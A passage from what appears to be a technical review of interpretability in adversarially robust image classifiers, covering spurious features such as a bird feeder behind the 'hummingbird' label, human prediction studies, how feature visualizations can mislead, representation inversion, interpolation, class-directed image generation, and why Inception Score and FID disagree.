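and the class score is the sum of all the α_l(x) plus a constant. In the full representation, the direction for component l is w_c ⊙ v_l, so it belongs to one class and can use every coordinate.

Suppose there are two coordinates, and their contributions are (1, 1) in 80% of the hummingbird photographs and (3, 3) in the 20% that contain a feeder. The average is (1.4, 1.4). All the variation lies along v_1 = (1, 1)/√2, whose entries add up to √2. For a photograph with a feeder, ψ − ψ̄ is (1.6, 1.6), its component along v_1 is 1.6√2, and the contribution is √2 × 1.6√2 = 3.2. The component isolates the whole extra score that comes with the feeder, even though neither coordinate alone stands for the feeder.

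Neuhaus and colleagues computed these components for a robust ResNet-50 and visualized them by gradient steps from a plain gray image. They limited the change to 30, much less than the 500 or 1,000 of earlier work, to avoid exaggerating the features. From the first 128 components of each class, they selected the ten whose visualizations the network assigned to that class most confidently. A researcher then looked for components whose visualization, top training photographs and heatmaps all showed something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained in 233 classes.

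For "hummingbird", the second component matches a bird feeder. Moving along it from a gray image produces a picture of a feeder with no bird. About 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds contain a visible feeder, and the component picks these out. A person could easily name this direction correctly, but the presence of a feeder is the wrong reason to classify an image as "hummingbird".

To show that the error occurs in practice, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by this component and looked for pictures with the spurious feature but no hummingbird. They added pictures of feeders from Flickr because OpenImages has few. The robust network and three standard ones all labelled the selected pictures "hummingbird", including two that show bees on a feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Because the standard networks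 make the same mistake, it must come mainly from the training photographs, not from adversarial training.

When Neuhaus and colleagues applied both approaches to the robust network from *Salient ImageNet*, they found the feeder among the top five components for "hummingbird" but not among the top five coordinates. They also report that the coordinate method had found more spurious features across ImageNet, 630 in 357 classes. Its criteria were looser, because a feature could count as spurious even if it could not trigger the label alone.

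They then collected, for each of 100 spurious features, 75 photographs that contain the feature but not the class object. A classifier's score on this set is the probability that it rates a random real example of the class higher than a random photograph with only the spurious feature. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They also tried to repair each classifier by removing the positive contributions of the spurious directions from its class scores. For each classifier other than the robust one, they first found the direction in its own features that varied most closely with each spurious component.

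| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used in the search | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Robust ResNet-50 from *Salient ImageNet* | 57.9% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| BEiT-L, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The robust networks did worst. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the one in the top row, because Neuhaus and colleagues used its directions to rank the candidate photographs. But the second robust network was not used in the selection, and it did almost as badly. The other networks are larger and far more accurate, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap. Still, the figures show that a network with recognizable features can be using the wrong ones.

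The repair lowered the robust networks' accuracy by less than one point and raised their scores by more than 0.11. It also helped every standard network in the table, though only slightly in some cases. A direction that people identified in a robust network therefore has a usable counterpart in standard networks, where plain gradient steps could not have produced an image of it.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

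Asking people to name a feature doesn't show whether the name is useful. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) had people predict activations instead. A crowd worker sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then picks which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 18 reference images are photographs in one condition and feature visualizations in the other.

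The experiment tested 767 randomly selected units from nine networks, with 30 different participants for each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The researchers included a robust ResNet-50 among the nine networks because of the claims by Engstrom and colleagues.

With feature visualizations as references, people did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also did better on it than on every other network in this condition except GoogLeNet, an old standard network for which earlier researchers had tuned the visualization method. This is the best evidence that the advantage of robust features is more than a matter of taste, because people had to use the pictures to make predictions.

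Photographs still helped people far more than visualizations did, even for the robust network. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. As with Network Dissection, the benefit of robust training appears mainly in the synthetic images, not in how well people understand the units from ordinary photographs.

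The experiment tests the 2019 pictures only indirectly. Zimmermann and colleagues first picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, so most of the units were in layers well before the representation. Their visualizations also used regularization, including a term that makes the images for one unit differ. The regularization may have hidden part of a robust network's advantage, since its plain gradient images are already recognizable.

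People also probably understood the units less well than an 80% success rate suggests. The two photographs came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose somewhat less extreme ones, at the 99th percentile of activation, performance dropped sharply with photographs and fell close to chance with visualizations. They ran this harder test on only two networks, both non-robust, so it is unclear whether people would do better with robust units.

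Such experiments are too expensive to run on every unit. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and they released their data to help others build automatic measures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes such measures, including one for how clear the common theme of a unit's top examples is and one for whether those examples contain several distinct meanings. User studies compared these measures with human judgment.

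Other researchers train sparse autoencoders instead of using single coordinates. A sparse autoencoder expresses a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, and each direction is meant to have one meaning. Researchers typically score a direction by having a language model describe it from its activations, then testing the description on a prediction task. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that these directions can also hide mixed meanings and duplicate one another. The names given to learned directions therefore still need testing.

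### When a visualization misleads

All the visualizations described so far show what makes a unit's value very large. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue that this may reveal little about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. They support the claim with two manipulated networks, a test on an unmodified one, and proofs.

The first manipulation adds a small circuit to Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). Part of the circuit is a classifier that distinguishes real photographs from feature visualizations with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the response of a feather unit when the input is a photograph, and the response of a different unit, for example one for donuts, when it is a visualization. The combined unit therefore responds to feathers in practical use, but its visualization shows a donut. Adding such circuits to every unit of the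 last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The second manipulation needs no such classifier. Feature visualizations usually produce much larger activations than any photograph. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero unless activations exceed the normal range. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

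Nobody suspects that the robust networks of 2019 contained such circuits, but the examples show that a network's visualizations can fail to match its behavior on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this also happens without tampering, using the unmodified Inception-V1. They took the visualization of a class, such as "cat", and compared the activations it caused in each layer with those caused by photographs of real cats. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the level for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the level for photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

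The proofs show that, for neural networks in general, knowing a unit's highest and lowest values and the images that produce them isn't enough to predict its value on other images. Any prediction rule can be wrong by at least half of the unit's range, which is no better than always guessing the midpoint, because another network could have the same two extreme images and behave differently everywhere else. For example, two units might both reach their maximum on the same picture of stripes, while only one of them also responds strongly to teapots.

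These results do not all apply equally to unregularized visualizations from robust networks. The proofs apply in full because they concern the maximum itself, not the method of finding it. However, they show only that a picture of stripes does not guarantee that a unit detects stripes, not that such pictures are usually misleading.

The manipulation with extra units should also work on long unregularized walks, because they too reach unusually large activations. The circuit with the built-in classifier is more limited, because it relies on visualizations normally starting from noise and never looking like photographs. If a walk starts from a real photograph, as many of those by Engstrom and colleagues did, the circuit would at first output the unit's real response.

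The results from the unmodified network are the least likely to apply to robust networks, because that test used a standard network and regularized images. A robust network might do better, and the results of Zimmermann and colleagues give some reason to expect this. Finding out would require running the same layer-by-layer test on a robust network, because how natural the pictures look is not enough to tell.

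The proofs have one partial exception that seems relevant to robust networks. If a coordinate's value is known to change slowly everywhere, its extreme images provide some information about nearby images. Suppose the value ranges from 0 to 1 and a photograph lies at a distance of 100 from the image with the highest value. The photograph is certain to score at least one half only if the value can never change by more than 0.005 per unit of distance. Adversarial training encourages slow change only in the loss, and only within a distance of 3.0 from the training photographs. It does not guarantee that a coordinate changes slowly along the whole path between the photograph and the extreme image.

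Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with real images. In the bird feeder work, for example, the gray picture that turned into a feeder suggested the problem, and photographs of feeders without hummingbirds confirmed it.

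## What does matching a whole representation recover?

Feature visualization raises one coordinate and leaves the other 2,047 free to change. Representation inversion constrains all 2,048 by searching for an image whose representation matches that of a chosen photograph. If a robust network's coordinates correspond to things that people notice, an image that matches on all of them should look like the photograph.

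### The procedure

Let x₁ be the seed and x₂ the target photograph. The procedure looks for

x₁′ = x₁ + argmin over δ of ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

The optimization uses only the target's 2,048 feature values, not its pixels. Half the squared distance between R(x) and R(x₂) has the gradient J(x)ᵀ(R(x) − R(x₂)), so each downhill step follows J(x)ᵀv, where v = R(x₂) − R(x). The steps have the same form as before, but v changes as x does. Engstrom and colleagues took 10,000 steps of size 1, fifty times as many as for a single coordinate.

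We can't expect matching a representation to recover the target picture exactly. A picture has 150,528 entries and its representation has 2,048, so at any picture there are at least 148,480 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the representation unchanged to first order. Many pictures therefore have nearly the same representation, and the important question is whether they look alike to people.

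In a standard network, images with nearly the same representation often don't look alike. The search easily finds a close match to the target's representation, but the resulting image looks almost identical to the seed. If the seed shows a dog and the target a turtle, the result still looks like the dog but has nearly the same representation as the turtle. The class scores depend only on R(x), so they nearly match too. The result is an adversarial example that closely matches the target's whole representation, not just its label.

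For a robust network, the resulting image has the target's main features but is not an exact copy, whether the search starts from another photograph or from noise. Engstrom and colleagues drew the starting photographs and targets at random from the test set. They got similar results with a network trained on all of ImageNet.

### Is this only local robustness?

A tiny change to a dog image may fail to produce a turtle's representation simply because adversarial training makes the network stable under changes of up to 3.0. If so, a change slightly larger than 3.0 might match the turtle's representation without making the image look like a turtle.

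Engstrom and colleagues checked by limiting the search to a radius r around the seed and measuring how close it could get:

d(r) = min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r of ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂ / ‖R(x₂)‖₂

A value of 0 is a perfect match. With the standard network, the search came close to the target's representation without moving far from the seed. With the robust network, it could not get close until r was much larger than 3.0. The paper concludes that images may have to look similar to have similar representations.

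The distances alone don't establish this. Suppose a "representation" consisted of 2,048 random, mutually perpendicular pixel patterns. Two photographs 130 apart would then differ by about 15 along those patterns, so matching them would take a change of about 15, five times the training budget. That is only 0.04 per entry when spread over the whole picture, so the result would be the seed with faint noise on top. So a large r rules out a match just outside the budget, but a match further out could still be meaningless.

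The pictures are better evidence. Even when Engstrom and colleagues kept r small, which made the match poor, some salient features of the target appeared in the robust network's results. The random patterns would not produce such features.

### Asking people, and searching for counterexamples

In 2019 the researchers judged the resemblance by eye. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, put the question to crowd workers. They also suspected that the answer depended on how one searched for the matching image, since earlier papers had reached opposite conclusions with different methods. Their search minimises

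‖R(x) − R(x₂)‖₂ / ‖R(x₂)‖₂ + λ P(x)

They compared three choices of P. The first, P = 0, is the plain search used by Engstrom and colleagues. The second penalises rough, unnatural-looking pictures. The third is adversarial and rewards pictures that look different from the target, while the first term of the objective still pulls their representations towards the target's. They measured this visual difference with LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from a network's early layers and tuned on human similarity judgments.

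For the plain search, workers took two tests. In one, they saw the result and chose whether it looked more like the target or the random-noise seed. In the other, they matched three results to three targets, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Three workers completed each survey, which covered 100 images. For all three searches, the first test was also run with LPIPS instead of workers.

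| ImageNet network | People: closer to target | People: correct matches | LPIPS: plain search | LPIPS: natural-image penalty | LPIPS: adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 46.8% | 0.3% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 38.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
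| Standard VGG16 | 0.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust VGG16 | 95.5% | 91.8% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 11.0% |

The human columns clearly confirm the 2019 observation. The first test is easy, because any trace of the target makes a picture look less like noise. But people also correctly matched 97.1% of the robust ResNet-50's results when the three targets were chosen to look alike.

The last column, however, shows that for every robust network in the table, the adversarial search usually found images with nearly the target's representation that were closer to the noise than to the target, as measured by LPIPS. So even in a robust network, two images can have similar representations without looking similar. This doesn't contradict the narrower claim that plain gradient steps from an unrelated seed tend to produce images that look like the target.

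The severity of the adversarial result is somewhat uncertain. The search used LPIPS to push pictures away from the target, and the same measure was then used to score them, so some may look more like the target to a person than their scores suggest. Nanda and colleagues did not run the human tests on these images, although their published examples look nothing like the targets. LPIPS scores were also much lower than human scores on the plain search, where the robust ResNet-50 got 51.0% with LPIPS and 99.5% with people.

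Robustness did not guarantee a good result either. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, people judged 96.0% of a robust ResNet-18's results closer to the target, but only 38.8% of a robust VGG16's. The two networks had similar accuracy under attack, 50.9% and 48.4%. Something about the architecture matters, but it did not hurt the robust VGG16 on ImageNet.

Labels were less important. Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without labels to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture. When the alterations included adversarial ones, the network's results matched their targets better than those of the best robust network trained with labels, at least through the early and middle stages of training.

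### Pictures from outside the training classes

Engstrom and colleagues took a network trained to tell nine groups of animals apart and inverted its representations of photographs from other ImageNet classes and of structured random patterns, starting from noise each time. The results resembled their targets, which suggests that the network keeps more than what helps with animals. Nanda and colleagues similarly found that workers could judge results for unfamiliar targets, including noise, and that the ranking of the networks did not change.

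So the 2,048 coordinates carry a good deal of general visual information that the nine labels don't require.

Some training images are recovered less well. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 robust ResNet-18s in six different ways and found 5,217 training images that every network misclassified and 21,899 that every network got right. Larger architectures had fewer of these shared failures, with 1,559 for the largest. When Lee and Chung inverted a network's features, the images that every network got right kept clear content, while the ones that every network misclassified turned into noise or distorted shapes. These inversions are examples, not a count, but they suggest that a small robust network can lack usable features for some of the images it was trained on.

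The effect extends beyond classifiers. CLIP is a pair of networks that maps pictures and captions into one shared space. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that inversion works on robust versions of its image network. For one target, different random seeds gave different pictures with the same content, sometimes mirrored left to right. The mirroring shows that the representation barely records left-right orientation. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports a similar test of the text network on 100 captions, in which robust versions gave better reconstructions on all four measures.

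### Training a decoder instead

Gradient inversion can fail on a standard network even when the features contain a lot of information about the picture, because a search from a seed only finds a picture with the right features, not necessarily the original. To find out what information the features contain about the original, one can train a decoder, a second network that produces an image from features.

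Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, trained identical decoders on standard and robust features. For a picture x with features f = F(x), the decoder G learned to reduce a weighted sum of three terms:

- ‖x − G(f)‖₁, the pixel error
- ‖f − F(G(f))‖₂², the error in the features of the reconstruction
- −log D(G(f)), where D is a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real pictures from reconstructions

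They mostly used AlexNet and took the features from its last convolutional layer. These form a 6 by 6 grid with 256 channels, or 9,216 numbers, so the features keep a rough layout of the picture, which a ResNet-50's representation averages away.

Reconstructions from robust features were more accurate, as measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the squared pixel error falls. With the pixel term alone, the ratio was 19.9 dB for robust features and 17.6 dB for standard ones, so the squared error was about 40% lower for robust features. With all three terms, the ratio was 17.2 dB for robust features and 15.1 dB for standard ones, although LPIPS was slightly better for the standard features. Robust features also gave a higher signal-to-noise ratio with VGG16 and with a residual network on CIFAR-10.

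The gap is modest compared with the one in the human tests, where the standard networks scored close to zero. A standard network's features evidently retain much of the image, but its Jacobian does not let gradient steps on the pixels recover it.

More robustness did not consistently help. Of four AlexNets trained with increasing budgets, the one with the second-smallest budget did best on LPIPS and on a measure of structural similarity, but the signal-to-noise ratio kept rising slightly as the budget grew.

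On robust features, the decoder also beat a gradient search in the style of Engstrom and colleagues, at 17.2 decibels against 16.7. But a decoder learns from many photographs what pictures usually look like, and can fill in plausible detail that the features don't contain. If it is trained to minimize squared pixel error, as in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025), the ideal decoder would output the average of the pictures that share the given features. Newer decoders draw a sample instead. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) presents one whose reconstructions produce largely the same outputs in other vision models as the originals do. This decoder needs features that keep the layout of the image, so it would not apply directly to R(x) in a ResNet-50.

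### Mixing two pictures

Inversion turns any list of 2,048 numbers into a picture, including lists that came from no photograph. Engstrom and colleagues used this to make a gradual transition between two photographs. They computed R(x₁) and R(x₂), mixed them in proportion λ, and inverted the mixture:

x_λ = argmin over x of ‖λ R(x₁) + (1 − λ) R(x₂) − R(x)‖₂

They repeated this for λ = 0, 1/T, 2/T and so on up to 1. At 10,000 steps per picture, a sequence of 11 pictures takes 110,000 gradient steps. If a coordinate for stripes is 2 in one photograph and 0 in the other, it should be 1 in the middle picture.

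Blending the pixels directly produces ghosting, where both objects show through each other. If R were linear, the blend's representation would equal the same blend of the two images' representations, so the pixel blend would already be a perfect solution. Any improvement on it therefore depends on the network being nonlinear. The robust network's intermediate images look plausible and show no ghosting. The standard network's look much like the pixel blends, which Engstrom and colleagues had used as seeds, so the search had again found a match without visibly changing its starting image.

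Before this, the usual tool for such transitions was a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from a real one. Moving in a straight line from one code to another gives a sequence of generated pictures. This path can only connect pictures that the generator can produce. If a photograph is outside that range, the generator's version of it is recognizable but rather different. Inverting a robust classifier allows any two photographs as endpoints.

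However, nothing in the objective requires the intermediate images x_λ to look like photographs, or neighboring images to resemble each other, and there may be no natural picture halfway between a dog and a crab. Exact invertibility does not solve this problem. Engstrom and colleagues point to networks that are invertible by construction, and so lose no information, but in which mixing representations still fails to give meaningful transitions.

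### Shortest paths instead of straight lines

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A generator supplies the pictures, and a robust ResNet-50 measures how much they change. A geodesic is a shortest path under some measure of length. Here the length of a small step is how much it changes the network's features at five depths, instead of only at the last layer.

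The path is a sequence of latent codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T. Writing h_k for the features at depth k and N_k for their number, the method minimises, apart from a constant factor,

E = Σ_i Σ_k (1/N_k) ‖h_k(g(z_{i+1})) − h_k(g(z_i))‖₂²

Dividing by N_k stops the largest layer from dominating. Squaring the steps favors steps of equal size. If a feature must rise from 0 to 1 in two steps, the squares add up to 0.5 for steps of 0.5 and 0.5, but to 0.82 for steps of 0.9 and 0.1. The method starts from a straight line between the latent codes of two pictures, keeps the ends fixed, and adjusts the codes in between for 200 iterations.

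If the features could take any values, the path that changes them least would be a straight line through feature space, with equal steps, as in the 2019 interpolation. The path bends because the generator has to produce every picture on it. The method thus replaces a series of separate inversions, each of which may end at any picture, with a single path that stays among the generator's pictures and changes the features as little as possible.

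The generator contributes much of the realism. Zaher and colleagues used the image generators StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, with separate models for faces, animals and plant leaves. Finely detailed fur in an intermediate picture is therefore not evidence that the robust classifier encodes that detail.

Zaher and colleagues held the generator fixed and compared four paths: a straight line between latent codes, and shortest paths with distance measured in pixels, by a standard ResNet-50, and by the robust network. The standard network's paths improved on the first two but still showed fading and abrupt changes of class, while the robust network's paths were smooth. Comparing the two networks isolates the effect of robust training, but the evidence consists of example pictures judged by eye.

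Zaher and colleagues' numerical test of smoothness leaves out the standard network. On animal pictures, the average LPIPS change between neighboring images was 0.07 on the robust path and 0.51 on a straight latent line. The 0.51 is odd because they elsewhere report an average distance of only 0.24 between the two ends of such paths. Either the images along the straight lines stray far from the endpoints, or the two figures cover different pairs.

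The method uses smooth transitions to explain a standard classifier by showing how a picture would have to change to receive another label. After finding the first path, it lets the far end move and adds the classifier's loss, with a weight that grows over 300 further steps. It periodically moves the end back to the nearest point on the path that already has the new label. A cat turns into a dog while keeping much the same pose and background.

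In this second stage, Zaher and colleagues also tried dropping the path and moving the latent code only to satisfy a standard classifier. The results had an FID of 25.4, and most were adversarial examples, so a generator alone evidently doesn't prevent meaningless changes. Replacing the classifier with a robust one lowered the FID to 13.2, and the full method, applied to a standard classifier, lowered it to 8.5.

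Unlike the 2019 interpolation, the method needs a good generator for each kind of picture. It also needs the robust network's features to be meaningful along the whole path, but training enforced stability only within a distance of 3.0 from ImageNet photographs. Zaher and colleagues warn that the measure may lose its meaning on long paths or on pictures unlike the network's training images.

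## How does moving toward a class produce an image of it?

In a robust network, gradient steps that raise a class score tend to produce a picture that people recognise as the class. Unlike representation inversion, which takes target values for all 2,048 coordinates from a photograph, this method needs no photograph. The score is a single weighted sum of the coordinates, so a great many other pictures could also make it large, and most of them might be meaningless. Researchers reported the recognisable images in 2018, a year before the work on single coordinates.

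### Attacks that look like the wrong class

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied how attacks on robust classifiers change a picture. They started with a test photograph and used PGD to raise the loss for its correct label, without targeting a particular wrong label. They allowed much larger changes than in training so that the changes would be visible. They trained their classifier for the nine animal groups with an ℓ2 limit of 1 and attacked it with a limit of 40. For CIFAR-10, the limits were 0.314 and 4.7.

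Attacks on a standard network produced what looked like noisy copies of the photograph, while attacks on a robust network produced images with salient features of another class, which a person could often take for members of that class. The attack budget was the same for both kinds of network. Robust networks behaved the same way whether they were trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes. A classifier can't be trained to withstand attacks this large, because changes of this size may alter the correct label.

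Tsipras and colleagues also blended each photograph with its attacked version, pixel by pixel, in varying proportions. The sequence looked like a smooth change from one animal into another. Pixel blends of two unrelated photographs show ghosting, but the attacked version is the original photograph plus a change δ, so every blend is that photograph plus a fraction of δ. Tsipras and colleagues compared these sequences to the transitions that GANs produce and conjectured that they have a common cause, since robust training and GAN training both solve a min-max problem.

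Earlier work had found the effect on simpler data, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised large input gradients during training and found that attacks on images of digits and letters resembled the target class. Goodfellow described something similar in 2015 for a simple type of classifier on handwritten digits.

Santurkar and colleagues later called the property unique to robust classifiers. That holds for plain gradient steps, but *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (Jalwana, 2020) reports that standard networks can also produce features of the target class if the optimizer follows a gradient averaged over many images.

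### Raising many coordinates together: from horse to zebra

To reach a chosen class c, one lowers the loss for that class, which is the same as raising the logarithm of its probability p_c. The direction v is then the one given earlier for log-probabilities, which can also be written as a difference:

v = w_c − Σ_k p_k w_k = (1 − p_c)(w_c − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average of the other classes' directions, weighted by their current probabilities. PGD divides the gradient by its length, so the factor 1 − p_c has no effect on the step. Each step therefore follows the difference between the chosen class's direction and w̄.

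Suppose a classifier knows only horses and zebras and has three coordinates, for stripes, hooves and a brown coat. Let the zebra direction be (2, 1, −1) and the horse direction (−1, 1, 1). Subtracting the horse direction from the zebra direction gives (3, 0, −2), so a step toward "zebra" pushes stripes up and the brown coat down. The step puts no weight on hooves because they count equally toward both classes, though the hooves coordinate may still change along with the others.

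Santurkar and colleagues carried out this translation on real photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 only to tell horses from zebras, making it robust to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 5. Taking 80 steps of size 0.5 from a horse photograph toward "zebra" then gave the horse stripes. The same method, with a new classifier for each pair, turned apples into oranges and summer landscapes into winter ones. Earlier methods typically trained a GAN for such translations. The classifier needs two labelled sets of photographs, but the horses and zebras don't have to be paired by pose.

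The loss has no term for preserving the horse's outline or the field behind it. They probably remain because features common to both animals have little weight in the difference between the class directions, and because the image moves only a short distance. Eighty steps of 0.5 can move it by at most 40, or about 0.10 per entry if the change is spread evenly, while a full feature visualization can move it by 200.

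Santurkar and colleagues also show random examples of the translation done with a classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With this classifier, the rivals change as the image changes. For a horse photograph, the main rival at the start is probably "sorrel", ImageNet's class for a kind of horse. Once the probability of "sorrel" has fallen, other classes dominate w̄, and the steps begin to remove their features instead.

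Engstrom and colleagues raise a single "stripes" coordinate, which adds stripes to whatever animal is in the picture. Raising the zebra probability instead changes every coordinate that separates zebras from competing classes, each in proportion to its weight. The log-probability is the class score minus a term shared by all classes, and w̄ comes from that term.

Leaving the shared term out may even help. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) generated ships from a robust CIFAR-10 classifier with and without it, and preferred the pictures made by raising the ship score alone. This is weak evidence, because they compared only ten pictures of one class for each version. They argue that training does little to shape the shared term, so its gradient adds noise unrelated to the label. The toy example suggests another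 possible reason. A picture that starts from noise has no horse to remove but does need hooves, which have a weight of 1 in the zebra direction alone and 0 in the difference.

### A horse made of blue sky

Moving along a class direction can only add features that the classifier associates with that class. When Santurkar and colleagues trained the horse and zebra classifier against ℓ∞ changes instead of ℓ2 changes, the translation from zebra to horse failed. The classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, so steps toward "horse" changed the wrong part of the picture.

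In another toy classifier, the two coordinates stand for stripes and blue sky, the horse direction is (−1, 2), and the zebra direction is (1, −1). The difference, horse minus zebra, is (−2, 3). A step in that direction raises the horse score relative to the zebra score, but it puts more weight on making the sky blue than on removing the stripes.

Adversarial training does not rule out such a direction. An attacker with a small perturbation budget can't turn a brown hillside blue, so a large blue area remains a reliable cue under attack. If it appears more often with horses than with zebras, relying on it lowers the training loss. The bird feeder in the "hummingbird" direction is the same kind of error. The error is also easy to make with only two classes, because any property that differs between the two sets of photographs can help separate them.

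Santurkar and colleagues write that a classifier may learn little about the objects if its task is too simple, and they recommend larger and harder datasets. They add that generative methods for translation also sometimes change the background instead of the animal. They don't explain why the ℓ2 version avoided the problem, and one failed classifier isn't enough to determine whether the choice of norm was responsible.

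### Generating a picture from a random seed

Translation starts from a photograph. To generate new pictures of a class, Santurkar and colleagues started from a random seed instead and kept the rest of the procedure. The gradient steps are deterministic, so the same starting point always gives the same picture, and all the variety must come from the seeds.

They drew the seeds from a multivariate normal distribution fitted to the training photographs of the class y:

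x₀ ~ N(μ_y, Σ_y)

The mean μ_y is the average photograph of the class, and the covariance Σ_y describes how each pair of pixel values varies together. At full size, the covariance would have 150,528² entries, or about 23 billion. Santurkar and colleagues therefore shrank the photographs by a factor of four in each direction, to 56 by 56 pixels, which reduced the covariance to about 89 million entries. They then enlarged each seed by repeating every pixel in a four-by-four block.

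An equivalent way to draw a seed shows what it contains. If the class has n photographs x_i and the z_i are independent standard normal random numbers, then

x₀ = μ_y + (1/√n) Σ_i z_i (x_i − μ_y)

has exactly the fitted distribution. Each seed is the average photograph plus a random mixture of the ways in which the real photographs differ from it. With nearly 1,300 photographs per ImageNet class, no single one stands out. The seed inherits typical colours and a rough layout, such as a bright top and a green bottom, but the mixing destroys the outlines of individual animals.

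From the seed, PGD looks for

x = argmin over ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ 40 of L(x′, y)

by taking 60 steps of size 1. The steps are those of adversarial training, except that they go downhill. The code in the guide *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, which documents the group's software library, also clips every entry to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. After the last step, the picture is finished. The procedure uses no second network and no penalty for unnatural images.

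A budget of 40 is about thirteen times the training budget of 3, but spread evenly it changes each entry by only 0.10, or 26 of 255 brightness levels. The steps can make larger changes where edges and textures are needed, but not across the whole image. Much of the overall colour in an ImageNet sample must therefore come from the seed, while the recognisable detail comes from the classifier. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Santurkar and colleagues took 60 steps of 0.5, which can change each of the 3,072 entries by 0.54 on average, so the final image may keep little of the seed.

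The researchers judged the results diverse and realistic, and they published random samples instead of selected ones. They had not tuned the network or its training settings for generating images. They suggested that richer seed distributions, such as several normal distributions per class, would improve the pictures. Later work on sample quality tested other seeds and training methods.

The classifier that generated the ImageNet pictures labelled only 45% of ordinary photographs correctly, yet moving along its class directions still produced pictures of the intended class. Accuracy on ImageNet depends heavily on telling similar classes apart, including more than a hundred kinds of dog. A network that confuses two terrier breeds loses accuracy, but moving toward either breed can still produce a convincing terrier.

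### Why the two quality scores disagree

Santurkar and colleagues compared their samples with those of BigGAN, then the leading image generator for ImageNet. Their samples had a better Inception Score (259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN) but a much worse FID (36.0, against 7.4).

The two BigGAN figures come from different networks. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) describes BigGAN and a deeper version, each trained at several image sizes. It also describes a setting that trades variety for quality by redrawing any entry of the random latent code that exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold gives more typical and less varied images. The table pairs each Inception Score with the FID from the same generator at the same setting.

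| Generator | Picture width | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 224 | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN, set to match the Inception Score of real photographs | 256 | 233.1 | 9.3 |
| BigGAN, set for the highest Inception Score | 256 | 291 | 25 |
| BigGAN-deep, set to match the Inception Score of real photographs | 128 | 166.5 | 7.4 |

The robust classifier's apparent advantage disappears in the third row, where Brock and colleagues set BigGAN to maximise the Inception Score and it did better on both measures. The 233 in the second row is roughly what real validation photographs score at that size. Generated pictures with a score of 259 therefore beat real photographs that the reference network never saw in training, and they can't have done so by being more realistic.

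Santurkar and colleagues' explanation is that their samples are themselves adversarial examples, since each is made by gradient steps that raise a classifier's confidence in a label. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an image made to raise one network's confidence in a label also raises the confidence of others. The Inception network that computes the score is one of those others, and a more confident prediction from it raises the score.

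Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, provide an identity that separates the two things the score measures:

log IS = H(y) − H(y|x)

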